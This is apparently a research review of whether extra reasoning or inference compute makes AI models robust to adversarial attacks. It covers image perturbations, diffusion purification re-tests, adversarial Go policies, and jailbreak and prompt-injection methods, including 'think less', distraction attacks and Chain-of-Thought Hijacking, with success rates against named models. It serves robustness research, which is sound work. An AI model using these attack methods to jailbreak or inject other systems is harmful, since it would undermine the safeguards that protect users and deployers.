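Repetitions are also a poor measure of computation. Going from one repetition to five raised the attacker's steps by a factor of 1.24, which gives an exchange slope of 0.14 if we treat repetitions as the defender's budget. But the sentence is short compared with the rest of the input. If the four extra copies added 10% to the computation, the slope would be about 2.3. At the larger limit, none of the models took many steps to break. Even Delta2's average of 63 steps is below the minimum that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018.

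A limit of 64/255 lets the attacker change each pixel's value by about a quarter of its full range, which is enough to visibly redraw the picture. The successful attacks on Delta2 gave the ball flat faces and corners, and with enough of these changes "Cube" becomes a reasonable answer.

In another experiment, an image contained a written insult, and the attacker altered the rest of the image to make the model repeat it. The researchers tested a rule telling the model to disregard text in the image. When they also started the model's reply with a correct description of the image, the rule made Delta2 much less likely to repeat the insult, made no clear difference to FARE-LLaVA, and seemed to make LLaVA slightly easier to attack. Without that opening, the rule had little effect on any of the models.

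### Reasoning about altered photographs

The researchers then used the Attack-Bard photographs again, asking five models to label each image either immediately or after describing it. The two larger models chose from 1,000 labels and the other three from 30.

| Model | Clean images, accuracy without and with reasoning | Altered images, accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% |
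| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5%, 68.5% | 27.0%, 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0%, 67.5% | 13.0%, 18.0% |

Only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly on altered images by the researchers' standard, but LLaVA, which had no adversarial training, also labelled 13 more of the 200 images correctly after reasoning, compared with 19 more for FARE-LLaVA. Delta2 did equally well on clean and altered images even without reasoning, so the alterations were hardly an attack on it, and reasoning just made it better at labelling photographs. The results for the two large models are useful mainly for showing that size doesn't make up for a lack of adversarial training.

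The test closest to Zaremba and colleagues' used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, which combines an image encoder with GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that gained the most from reasoning in the jailbreak tests described earlier. On altered images, thousands of tokens of reasoning helped the combined model little until the researchers retrained its image encoder on attacks. After that, longer reasoning helped significantly. For a photograph of a weevil, the retrained model's reasoning mentioned the insect's snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. The original model's reasoning mentioned the snout four times and concluded that it wasn't there, and the model gave the wrong answer.

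The encoder results also include an exception to the rich-get-richer pattern. Encoders trained with a small limit did better on altered images when the model reasoned for a single token, but gained less from longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that training had already captured most of the available improvement. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the hypothesis can then fit a robust model whether it gains a lot or a little from longer reasoning. An independent measure of how well the training data reflects an attack would help.

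The models are also mostly small, and neither of the two large ones had adversarial training. It is unknown whether a frontier model would show the same pattern. Adversarial training can reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Defences that hid their gradients

A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attacker's gradient is bad, and the reported results look the same either way. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the conditions in which each was claimed to be secure.

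They found three causes. Some defences include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding, and the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Others add randomness, so a gradient from one run may point the wrong way on the next, but the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. A third group passes the input through a network many times, which can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. The attacker can then search over a different set of variables that avoids the repeated passes.

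One sign of hidden gradients is that black-box attacks work better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack is probably faulty. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can show none of the usual signs and still seem strong because its gradients are bad.

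Extra computation at test time causes these difficulties. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine image defences that run an optimisation on each input, either to clean it up or to adjust the model. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of images the system still classifies correctly under attack.

| Inference time, relative to the underlying model | Originally reported | In the new test | Underlying model alone |
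|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

(The test of the 59× defence used a smaller limit, 2/255 instead of 8/255.)

Four of the nine defences made the underlying model easier to attack. The 176× defence did add 33.7 percentage points, but it started from a model with no robustness, and adversarially trained models that classify each image once do much better. These results show no sign that a defender gets more security by using more computation. They also differ from the hypothesis in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, since the models that were already robust gained nothing. These defences don't follow a written rule, so the results don't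 contradict that hypothesis, but they are a reason not to assume that extra computation will build on earlier robustness in general.

### Diffusion purification and its re-tests

The best-known later defence of this type is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise in small steps. The defence adds random noise to the input image to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. There must be enough noise to disrupt the attack, but not so much that it erases the content of the picture.

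Attacking DiffPure properly means calculating a gradient through every denoising step, and the memory this takes grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues saved memory with a shortcut called the adjoint method. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the shortcut gave poor gradients. Their attack imitates the defence with fewer, larger denoising steps and calculates the gradient through those directly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports a similar fall with a different attack, from 70.64% to 46.88%.

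The shortcut in Lee and Kim's attack affects how much compute the attacker needs relative to the defender, because the attacker did not have to match the defender's number of steps. In *ADBM* (2024), reducing the number of denoising steps did not significantly affect robustness for one common version of the denoiser. With that version, a defender could add denoising steps and make the gradient harder to calculate without making the system any harder to fool.

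An older shortcut, which treats the purified image as if it were the same as the input, works badly here, leaving DiffPure at 81.45% in Lee and Kim's tests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this is because diffusion purifiers make large structured changes even to clean images, whereas simple filters barely change them. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purified images were about three times as far from the original photograph as the attacked images were. This rules out the natural explanation that the defence works by restoring the original.

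### Why randomness hides a weakness without removing it

Liu and Wei also measured how much of DiffPure's strength came from its random noise. Each draw of noise gives, in effect, a slightly different classifier with its own most damaging direction of attack. Suppose an attack succeeds if it moves the image by at least γ in that direction. An attacker who moves a distance ε at an angle to it makes only part of the journey, so the attack succeeds if

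ρε > γ

where ρ is the cosine of the angle, 1 for a perfect aim and 0 for a useless one. For attacks prepared with one draw of noise and used on another, ρ averaged about 0.08. Averaging the gradient over many draws, the standard remedy, raised it to only about 0.17. At that value the attacker has to move about six times as far as one who knows the noise in advance.

The damaging direction still exists for every draw of the noise, even though the attacker can't find it reliably. When Liu and Wei used the same noise for the attack and the test, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. They regard 23.7% as the genuine part of the defence. That is a somewhat pessimistic forecast, because the attacker doesn't know the random numbers under the usual white-box rules, and a deployed system would draw new ones each time.

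However, an attacker can also resubmit the same image until they get a favourable draw. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that tests with a single draw understate this risk. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected errors in earlier gradient code and counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications failed. With both changes, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.19%. Repeated attempts gave attackers the same advantage against SAGE, whose verdict varied from one try to the next.

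A defender can spend ten times as much, purify ten copies, and take a majority vote. This raised robust accuracy to 39.45%, so here extra computation did bring some protection. But Kassis and colleagues then used a different attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a cap on each number. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.13% or less, even with a vote over 128 copies. The attack breaks the rules under which DiffPure originally claimed its robustness, although a real attacker has no reason to respect those rules. (A later section covers randomised smoothing, which also uses many noisy copies but proves a guarantee for a stated limit.)

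Reasoning in a language model has all three features that hide gradients. The model chooses discrete tokens, usually at random, and each choice affects thousands of later ones. A failed gradient attack on a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust. Zaremba and colleagues avoided part of the problem by optimising their soft tokens against reasoning that the model had already written. But the model may reason differently once the soft tokens are in the prompt, and longer reasoning gives it more room to do so. Some of the benefit they measured could come from this mismatch. However, unrestricted soft tokens worked nearly every time, so the gradients must have been of some use. A further experiment could optimise the soft tokens over many samples of reasoning for each problem and check whether the benefit of longer reasoning shrinks as the number of samples grows. This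 would help to show how much of the benefit comes from the mismatch.

### Open weights

Inference compute can protect a model only if the model uses it. When a developer publishes the weights, the user controls the software that produces each answer and can set the reasoning budget to anything, including zero. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, resisted the *Safety Paradox* jailbreak almost perfectly at high reasoning effort and hardly at all without reasoning, so someone who wants harmful answers from their own copy can turn the reasoning off. Models without such a setting are little better protected, because budget forcing can cut their reasoning short. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* used budget forcing to make InternVL answer after exactly one token of reasoning.

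An attacker who has the weights can choose how long the model reasons, so the developer's intended reasoning time no longer affects how much compute the attack needs, and the exchange slope is zero. The attacker can also leave out a separate filter, a majority vote or a warning in the prompt, so these defenses don't raise the required compute either.

Retraining goes further because it can also remove protection that the developer trained into the weights, and it doesn't always require much hardware. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports retraining the image encoder of a 20-billion-parameter model on one machine with four graphics processors. That retraining was meant to make the model more robust, but the same access also allows training that makes a model less robust. Panfilov and colleagues, for instance, removed the tendency to refuse from the models they used as attackers.

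Prompt injection is different, because the person running the model wants the defence to work. Suppose a company uses an open model to sort its email. An attacker can download the same model and practise on it without limit, and nobody can cut off their access. But the company still decides how long its own copy reasons, and it can add a filter or instructions that the attacker hasn't seen. Practice also takes more compute as the company's reasoning budget rises, if the attacker has to reproduce the reasoning on each try.

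Keeping the weights private gives only partial protection against an attacker who develops attacks on other models. The Attack-Bard photographs came from white-box attacks on a group of substitute models, and they fooled the image version of GPT-4 45% of the time.

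## Who gains when both sides raise their budgets?

Most of the curves so far vary only one side's budget, but two lines of research vary both. Howe and colleagues compare attack compute with the compute a defender spends on adversarial training. Researchers who attack Go programs compare the attacker's training with the search a program does before each move. That search is inference compute, so Go is the closer analogy to a model that reasons before it answers. Attackers mostly had the advantage in both cases, although their advantage over language models shrank as the models got larger.

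### Attack compute against adversarial training

Howe and colleagues tested the Pythia models described in the first section (up to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion). Six of the seven tasks were classification: spotting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, checking a password and comparing word lengths. The seventh measured refusals of harmful requests. On the classification tasks, an attack succeeds if the model misclassifies a text it had classified correctly before the attack.

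These classifiers don't reason before they answer, so the study can't show what longer reasoning would achieve. It does show how to measure an exchange slope properly, and its result for training is a useful comparison.

All three attacks add a short string to the text. RandomToken repeatedly tries sets of ten random tokens. BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the white-box search described earlier, is the strongest. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

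The central result is a plot for Pythia on the spam task. The horizontal axis shows the compute spent on adversarial training, and the vertical axis shows the compute GCG needs per email to reach a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so the slope of each line is the exchange slope. It is below 1 at every model size, so if both sides double their compute, the attack succeeds more often.

A slope below 1 has a simple interpretation. Howe and colleagues fit attack success ρ to attack compute κ with a straight line on logit and log scales, which at low success rates reduces to a power law, ρ ∝ κ^a. If adversarial training with compute D lowers ρ in proportion to D^(−d), then

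ρ ∝ κ^a × D^(−d), so holding ρ fixed requires κ ∝ D^(d/a)

The slope is d/a. It is below 1 when extra attack compute raises success faster than extra training compute lowers it.

The defender currently has the advantage, because it trains once while the attacker needs compute for each email. Before adversarial training, an attack that used a millionth of Pythia's pretraining compute succeeded half the time on the spam task. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The training used as much compute as ten attacks, which is very little for protection against all later ones.

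### Do larger models favour the defender?

In the same plot, the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, so an attacker needs more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

Part of the shift occurs because larger models take more compute to run. A model with 100 times as many parameters needs about 100 times the FLOPs for each attack step and each training round. If an attack still needed the same number of steps to beat a model trained for the same number of rounds, every point would move up and to the right by a factor of 100. On a line with a slope of 0.5, the attacker would then need ten times the compute at a given defence budget, even though the attack would take no more steps. Howe and colleagues also plot both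 budgets as shares of pretraining compute, which removes this effect for Pythia.

Canale reanalysed their published data for eight Pythia models, up to 2.6 billion parameters, and also found a real shift. The compute a defender needed to cut the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack on spam to 10% grew as N^0.60 for a model with N parameters (the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78). The attacker's compute for 128 steps grows in proportion to N, so it grew as the defender's compute to the power 1/0.60, a slope of about 1.7 across model sizes (roughly 1.3 to 2.4). The slope is therefore below 1 for a defender who trains the same model for longer, but above 1 for one who moves to a larger model and trains it to the same attack success rate.

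This second figure leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model. Adversarial training took about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N in this family, so including it brings the slope back to about 1. Whether to include it depends on why the developer wants a larger model. Most want one for its abilities, in which case the extra robustness requires little additional compute.

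There are several reasons to doubt the extrapolation:

- The models are far smaller than current frontier models. Canale's data also hint that the exponent rises with size, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.06). If it passed 1, larger models would become harder to defend relative to their pretraining compute.
- The training recipe changed with size. The smallest model had 60 rounds and the largest 5, while the attack used in training grew from 8 steps to 64 in both cases. By the third round, the largest model was training on attacks of about 42 steps and the smallest on attacks of about 11. That may be part of why large models needed fewer rounds. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, Canale's exponent was 0.25, but with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.
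- The task matters. Canale's reanalysis gave the same verdict for film reviews and passwords, but was inconclusive for word lengths.

Transfer to new attacks is a more serious problem, because a defender can't choose the attack. Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on RandomToken gave little protection against GCG, and in Canale's reanalysis no model trained that way reached the 10% target. Protection also depended on the position of the added string, which was at the end of the text during training. When Howe and colleagues moved it to 90% of the way through, the large models kept most of their robustness and the small ones kept less. When they moved it to the start, no model was reliably protected. They report that the slopes are even worse for the defender under a new attack or a new position.

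### Search as a defence in Go

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the network to examine how play might continue. Each visit in the search examines roughly one position, and more visits per move make the program stronger, much as a larger reasoning budget can improve a language model's answers.

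In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. They played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They lose to human amateurs, so their wins against KataGo don't come from playing Go well.

The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. (A GPU-day here is a day's work by one Nvidia V100 processor.) It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Search was a good defence against this, and with only 8 visits per move for KataGo, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%.

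Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which found a much deeper weakness. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimated at 14% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays near 100% until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
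|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. It takes over an hour per move at 10 million visits on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and giving it more did not help.

If each game is an independent attempt, the average number of games the attacker needed per win rose from 1.03 to 1.39 as KataGo's search grew by a factor of about 2,400, a slope of 0.04 on a log-log scale. More search helped, but at that rate no realistic amount would have been enough. This is likely because the search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so it is also affected by the network's blind spot for a danger that a human amateur can see at once.

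### Hardened Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the existing adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo with 32 visits. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version with 4,096 visits.

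*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of its own. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table combines these results with those of Wang and colleagues. The slopes are calculated from games per win, as above.

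| Victim | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the victim's | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 10% | 4,096 to 10 million | 97% to 72% | 0.04 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 4,096 to 100,000 | 47% to 17.5% | 0.3 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 4,096 to 65,536 | 65% to 27% | 0.3 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 4,096 to 65,536 | 75% to 56% | 0.1 |
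| Nine-round version, final attacker | 26% | 4,096 to 65,536 | 59% to 42% | 0.1 |
| Nine-round version, new attacker | 5% | 512 to 4,096 | 81% to 4% | 1.4 |

(The 10% in the top row is the later estimate by Tseng and colleagues for the adversary that Wang and colleagues put at 14%.)

Search worked better for most of the hardened versions than for the original, which fits the idea from the previous section that inference compute helps more when the underlying model is already robust. But the increase is irregular, and each slope is specific to one pairing of victim and attacker. In the last two rows, which have the same victim, longer search was an excellent defence against the new, briefly trained attacker but did little against the one that had trained for longer. Testing with only the briefly trained attacker would have been very misleading. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest judging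 a program by the adversary against which extra search helps it least.

Another defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the blind spot. A retrained adversary still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. However, that adversary's training compute was more than four times the victim's because the victim's training was unusually short.

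Hardening took a lot of compute as well. In the nine-round contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victim to resist them. The hardened program was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the unhardened version when both used 4,096 visits.

Those slopes are for an attacker that has already been trained. Tseng and colleagues also measured how much training the new attacker needed as the nine-round version searched more. Increasing the search fourfold, from 256 to 1,024 visits, slightly more than quadrupled the training compute needed, which gives a slope just above 1. The defender therefore seems to keep pace, but mostly because each practice game took more compute, since the defender searched four times as much in it. The number of games needed hardly grew. At 4,096 visits, the attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate, so more training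 of the same kind would not have helped.

### What each step costs

The same thing happens when a white-box attacker works on a reasoning model. Suppose the attack takes n steps, each with k passes through a model of N parameters, and each pass covers P tokens of prompt and R tokens of reasoning. With the usual approximation of 2N FLOPs per token, the attack uses about

A ≈ n × k × 2N(P + R)

If the defender makes the model reason for longer and the attacker needs no more steps, A still rises almost in proportion to R. With a 100-token prompt, going from 1,000 to 4,000 reasoning tokens multiplies A by 3.7, which gives a slope of 0.95. In general

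slope in FLOPs = slope in steps + R/(P + R)

When the reasoning is much longer than the prompt, the last term is close to 1. This is the white-box version of the earlier point about queries and tokens.

The attacker does have to run this computation, but, as in the earlier case, the extra 1 in the slope isn't evidence of robustness. It also complicates comparisons with Howe and colleagues, whose slopes don't include it because further adversarial training doesn't change the compute needed for each attack step. A slope of 0.5 in their units means that the attacker needs more steps, while a slope of 1 against a reasoning model could arise without any increase in steps.

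No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied both a model's reasoning budget and the attacker's budget in the same units. Zaremba and colleagues' maps vary both in different units, as do the experiments in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, which compare gradient steps with repetitions of a sentence. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) varies the costs of attack and defence together in a mathematical model, but its parameters are illustrative and don't come from attack data.

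Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the total FLOPs needed to jailbreak half of a set of requests on Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. This is the closest measurement of who gains when both budgets rise, if we treat model size as a form of inference compute. A model with 15 times as many parameters uses about 15 times the FLOPs for each token of its answer. The slopes below come from the paper's figures.

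| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (white-box) | 20.0 TFLOPs | 399.7 TFLOPs | 1.1 |
| PAIR (an attacking model rewrites the prompt) | 15.5 TFLOPs | 38.9 TFLOPs | 0.3 |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 TFLOPs | 22.8 TFLOPs | 0.4 |

(A TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs.)

Almost all of GCG's slope of 1.1 comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model, and only about 0.1 comes from extra steps. In the other two attacks, the target accounts for less of the total compute, because the judge and PAIR's attacking model stay the same size whatever the target. If a defender uses a target that takes more compute to run, the compute needed for these attacks therefore rises much less, and they already needed less than GCG.

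### How attackers avoid the cost

The slope includes the extra 1 only if the attacker runs the model with as much reasoning as the defender does. An attacker with the weights can instead optimise against a copy that reasons briefly, then use the result on the version that reasons at length. Each step then takes the same compute however long the defender's model reasons, and the slope reflects only the additional steps or failed transfers that longer reasoning causes. Zaremba and colleagues' soft-token attack took a related shortcut by reusing reasoning that the model had already written.

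Whether this saves compute depends on how often the attacks transfer. If a practice copy uses a sixteenth of the compute, the attacker comes out ahead when more than one attack in sixteen still works on the full version, even if optimising against the full version would always have succeeded. In Zaremba and colleagues' tests with human attackers, prompts found at the four lower effort levels still worked 19% of the time at the highest. Strings optimised with gradients may transfer less well than these human-written prompts.

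In Go, an adversary has to predict KataGo's replies to plan its moves. Simulating KataGo exactly, including its search, multiplies the adversary's compute by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues mostly used a simulation that needed less compute because it assumed KataGo would not search. With the early-passing trick, the adversary won 15% of games at 8 visits using this simpler simulation and 88% using the exact one. With the ring trick, the exact simulation brought no improvement at up to 128 visits, the most at which the researchers could practically compare the two. The ring-trick adversary never trained against more than 131,072 visits, yet it won most of its games at 10 million. It did not need more compute to counter KataGo's extra search because the weakness was still there.

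A smaller model can serve as the substitute too. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and used them on Qwen3-8B, a model 16 times as large. The strings succeeded on 15% of requests. By the one-in-sixteen rule this saves compute, but only for an attacker who doesn't mind which requests succeed. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so further optimisation on the small model would not have succeeded on the other 85%.

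Black-box attackers can shift computation from the target to a model of their own. An attack called ReNeLLM, for example, uses its own model to rewrite each prompt repeatedly before sending it. In tests by He and colleagues, it succeeded on 98.7% of requests with an average of 3.9 calls to the target, against 81.3% and 42.5 calls for Best-of-N. If the target reasons for longer, each call takes more compute, but the rewriting does not. Attackers who train against the target can shift less of their computation this way. *PISmith* needed 15,000 queries to a defended model during training and treats those queries as the main resource it uses, so training would take much more compute if the target reasoned four times as long.

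An attacker could also stop each attempt early. In the tests by Ri and colleagues described earlier, the first fifth of the reasoning usually determined whether the model would refuse, so the attacker could often judge a prompt from that fifth. This would cut the compute for each step to roughly a fifth. But that fifth grows in proportion to the full chain of reasoning, so the slope would stay the same.

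Defenders can use substitutes too, at least in adversarial training, where finding attacks to train on can take most of the compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) runs this search on a pruned copy of the model, then updates only a small part of the full model. If the attacks it finds are as useful for training as those found on the full model, this would move the lines in Howe and colleagues' plot to the left. Cutting compute by a constant factor would not make the lines steeper, so an attacker who doubled its compute whenever the defender did would still gain ground.

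## Can an attacker turn the defender's reasoning against it?

A defender can set an effort level or a maximum length for the model's reasoning, but the length and content of that reasoning also depend on the input, some of which the attacker wrote. An attacker can therefore try to make the model reason too briefly, reason about something irrelevant, or reason for so long that the cost harms the defender. If outsiders can read the reasoning, or if the model can act while it reasons, the attacker may not need the final answer.

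### Cutting the reasoning short

In an attack that Zaremba and colleagues call "think less", the attacker tries to make the model answer before it has reasoned much. Human testers found a prompt that did this, and the researchers combined it with a many-shot attack of 64 examples, which was enough examples to beat the models when they reasoned very little. The prompt sharply reduced o1-mini's reasoning, and the combined attack succeeded more often than an ordinary many-shot attack. It worked much less well on o1-preview, although the researchers warn that a different prompt might do better.

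This attack changes the exchange rate by lowering D, the defender's compute, instead of raising the attacker's. A defender who has selected high effort gets roughly the protection of low effort. Most of the other attacks in the study left the usual length of the reasoning about the same or increased it.

Zaremba and colleagues point out that the defender can see this attack happening. A provider counts reasoning tokens even when it hides them from users, so it can flag answers that used unusually few. Deciding what counts as few is difficult because easy questions need little reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only about 120 tokens on the jailbreak prompts described earlier without being told to hurry. A monitor would have to compare each request with similar ones. The defender could also force a minimum reasoning length, as budget forcing does, but it is unclear how much protection this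 would restore.

Some evidence from inside a model suggests that removing its reasoning weakens its refusals. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, altered the internal activations of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to push it towards compliance. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the model's original reasoning and 70% when they deleted it.

### Long runs that go wrong

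Zaremba and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes reasoned for far longer than the task seemed to require, apparently stuck in an unproductive loop. They call this "nerd sniping". At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on average in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length.

More reasoning can make attacks less successful on average even if the longest runs at high effort are the most vulnerable. Suppose that attacks succeed in 20% of all runs at low effort, but at high effort they succeed in 15% of the longest runs and 4% of the rest, for an average of about 4.6%.

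Comparing runs across effort levels gives better evidence about causes than comparing runs within a level, because the researchers chose the effort level but the model determined the length of each run. Within a level, a harder problem or a more confusing attack could make the model both reason for longer and fail more often. The longer reasoning would then not be the cause of the failures, and stopping the run early might make the outcome worse.

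A study of disrupted reasoning makes this explanation more plausible. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open models partway through problems the models had previously solved correctly, then let them continue. The models usually recovered, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". But random characters, irrelevant text and false steps could lengthen the reasoning by more than 200%. Disrupted runs were longer and somewhat more likely to end in a wrong answer, even though the extra reasoning was probably why most of them recovered.

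Attackers can still exploit long runs if they can cause them. The attacking model in Zaremba and colleagues' study sometimes found what they call a distraction attack, which gets the target to reason about something unrelated to the rule it should be applying. A researcher could test whether length itself does harm by stopping a random half of the unusually long runs early and comparing their results with those of the other half.

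### Reasoning that the attacker can read

The improvements that Wu and colleagues found on prompt injection and prompt extraction depend on the assumption that the attacker sees only the final answer. When the researchers checked for unwanted content anywhere in the reasoning, robustness fell as the reasoning budget grew, which they call an inverse scaling law. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B, another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, resisted about 90% of prompt injections with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens and less than 20% with 16,000. Its robustness to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%, and the models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

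For the injections, the average number of attempts per success would fall from 10 to about 1.2 as the defender's budget rises by a factor of 160. That is an exchange slope of about −0.4, so the attack would get easier as the defender uses more compute.

Their explanation treats each token as another chance for something to slip out. If every token has a probability of at least p of being one the attacker wants, whatever the model has written before it, then the probability that at least one appears in L tokens is at least

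1 − (1 − p)^L

With a p of one in 10,000, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This is the formula for repeated independent attempts, with tokens in place of attempts, and it has a similar weakness. Once a model has rejected an injected instruction and returned to its task, it may have almost no chance of writing the unwanted text later. The minimum p would then be close to zero, and the bound would guarantee almost nothing. R1-Qwen-14B's risk per token was clearly not constant. If 10% of the remaining prompts had failed in every 100 tokens, practically none would have survived to 16,000, but a substantial minority did.

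Even without any assumption about p, the chance of finding unwanted text somewhere in the reasoning can't fall as the reasoning grows, because the longer version contains the shorter one. The measure therefore guarantees the direction of the law, and the experiments mainly show how large the effect is. The measure may also unfairly penalize models that mention an injected instruction in order to reject it.

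How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants:

- **Prompt injection.** The attacker usually wants the model to do something or to give the user a particular answer. Unwanted text in the reasoning is mostly harmless if the final answer ignores it.
- **Prompt extraction.** Exposure defeats the defence completely. If a shop's assistant has a secret discount code in its instructions, reasoning that repeats the code while deciding not to reveal it has already revealed it.
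- **Harmful requests.** The model may work out dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. Anyone who can read the reasoning has the details.

A company that runs a chatbot can hide the reasoning from its users, even if the underlying model is open. This helps but isn't completely reliable. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest in which participants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini disclose their hidden reasoning. Both models revealed it at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

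Hiding the reasoning doesn't help when the model can act while it reasons. Some newer models call tools, such as a search engine or an email service, before they finish reasoning. An unsafe call takes effect immediately, even if the model rejects it later in its reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make calls in their reasoning, then giving them injected instructions. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 87% of the time with 8,000.

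This is only a proof of concept, since the models had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning. The score at 100 tokens may also be perfect partly because the model had no room to make any call, safe or unsafe. A defender can separate the two effects by checking each call before it runs, which makes the length of the preceding reasoning much less important.

### Burying the request

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, more directly challenge the idea that longer reasoning is safer. They began with a small test of s1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 100 harmful requests. The model complied with 27% of them when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned for its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning.

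These three figures are the rates at which one model complied with requests that had no puzzle around them, not success rates for the attack in the paper's title. The 80% condition changed the prompt as well as the length of the reasoning, and encouraging a model to work through a request step by step may itself make it more willing to help.

The hijacking attack places a harmful request after a long, harmless puzzle, so the target model may reason about the puzzle for several minutes before it gets to the request. An attacking model revises each prompt based on the target's reply and the length of its reasoning.

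| Target, 100 requests | Hijacking attack | Best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 65% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 66% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 22% |

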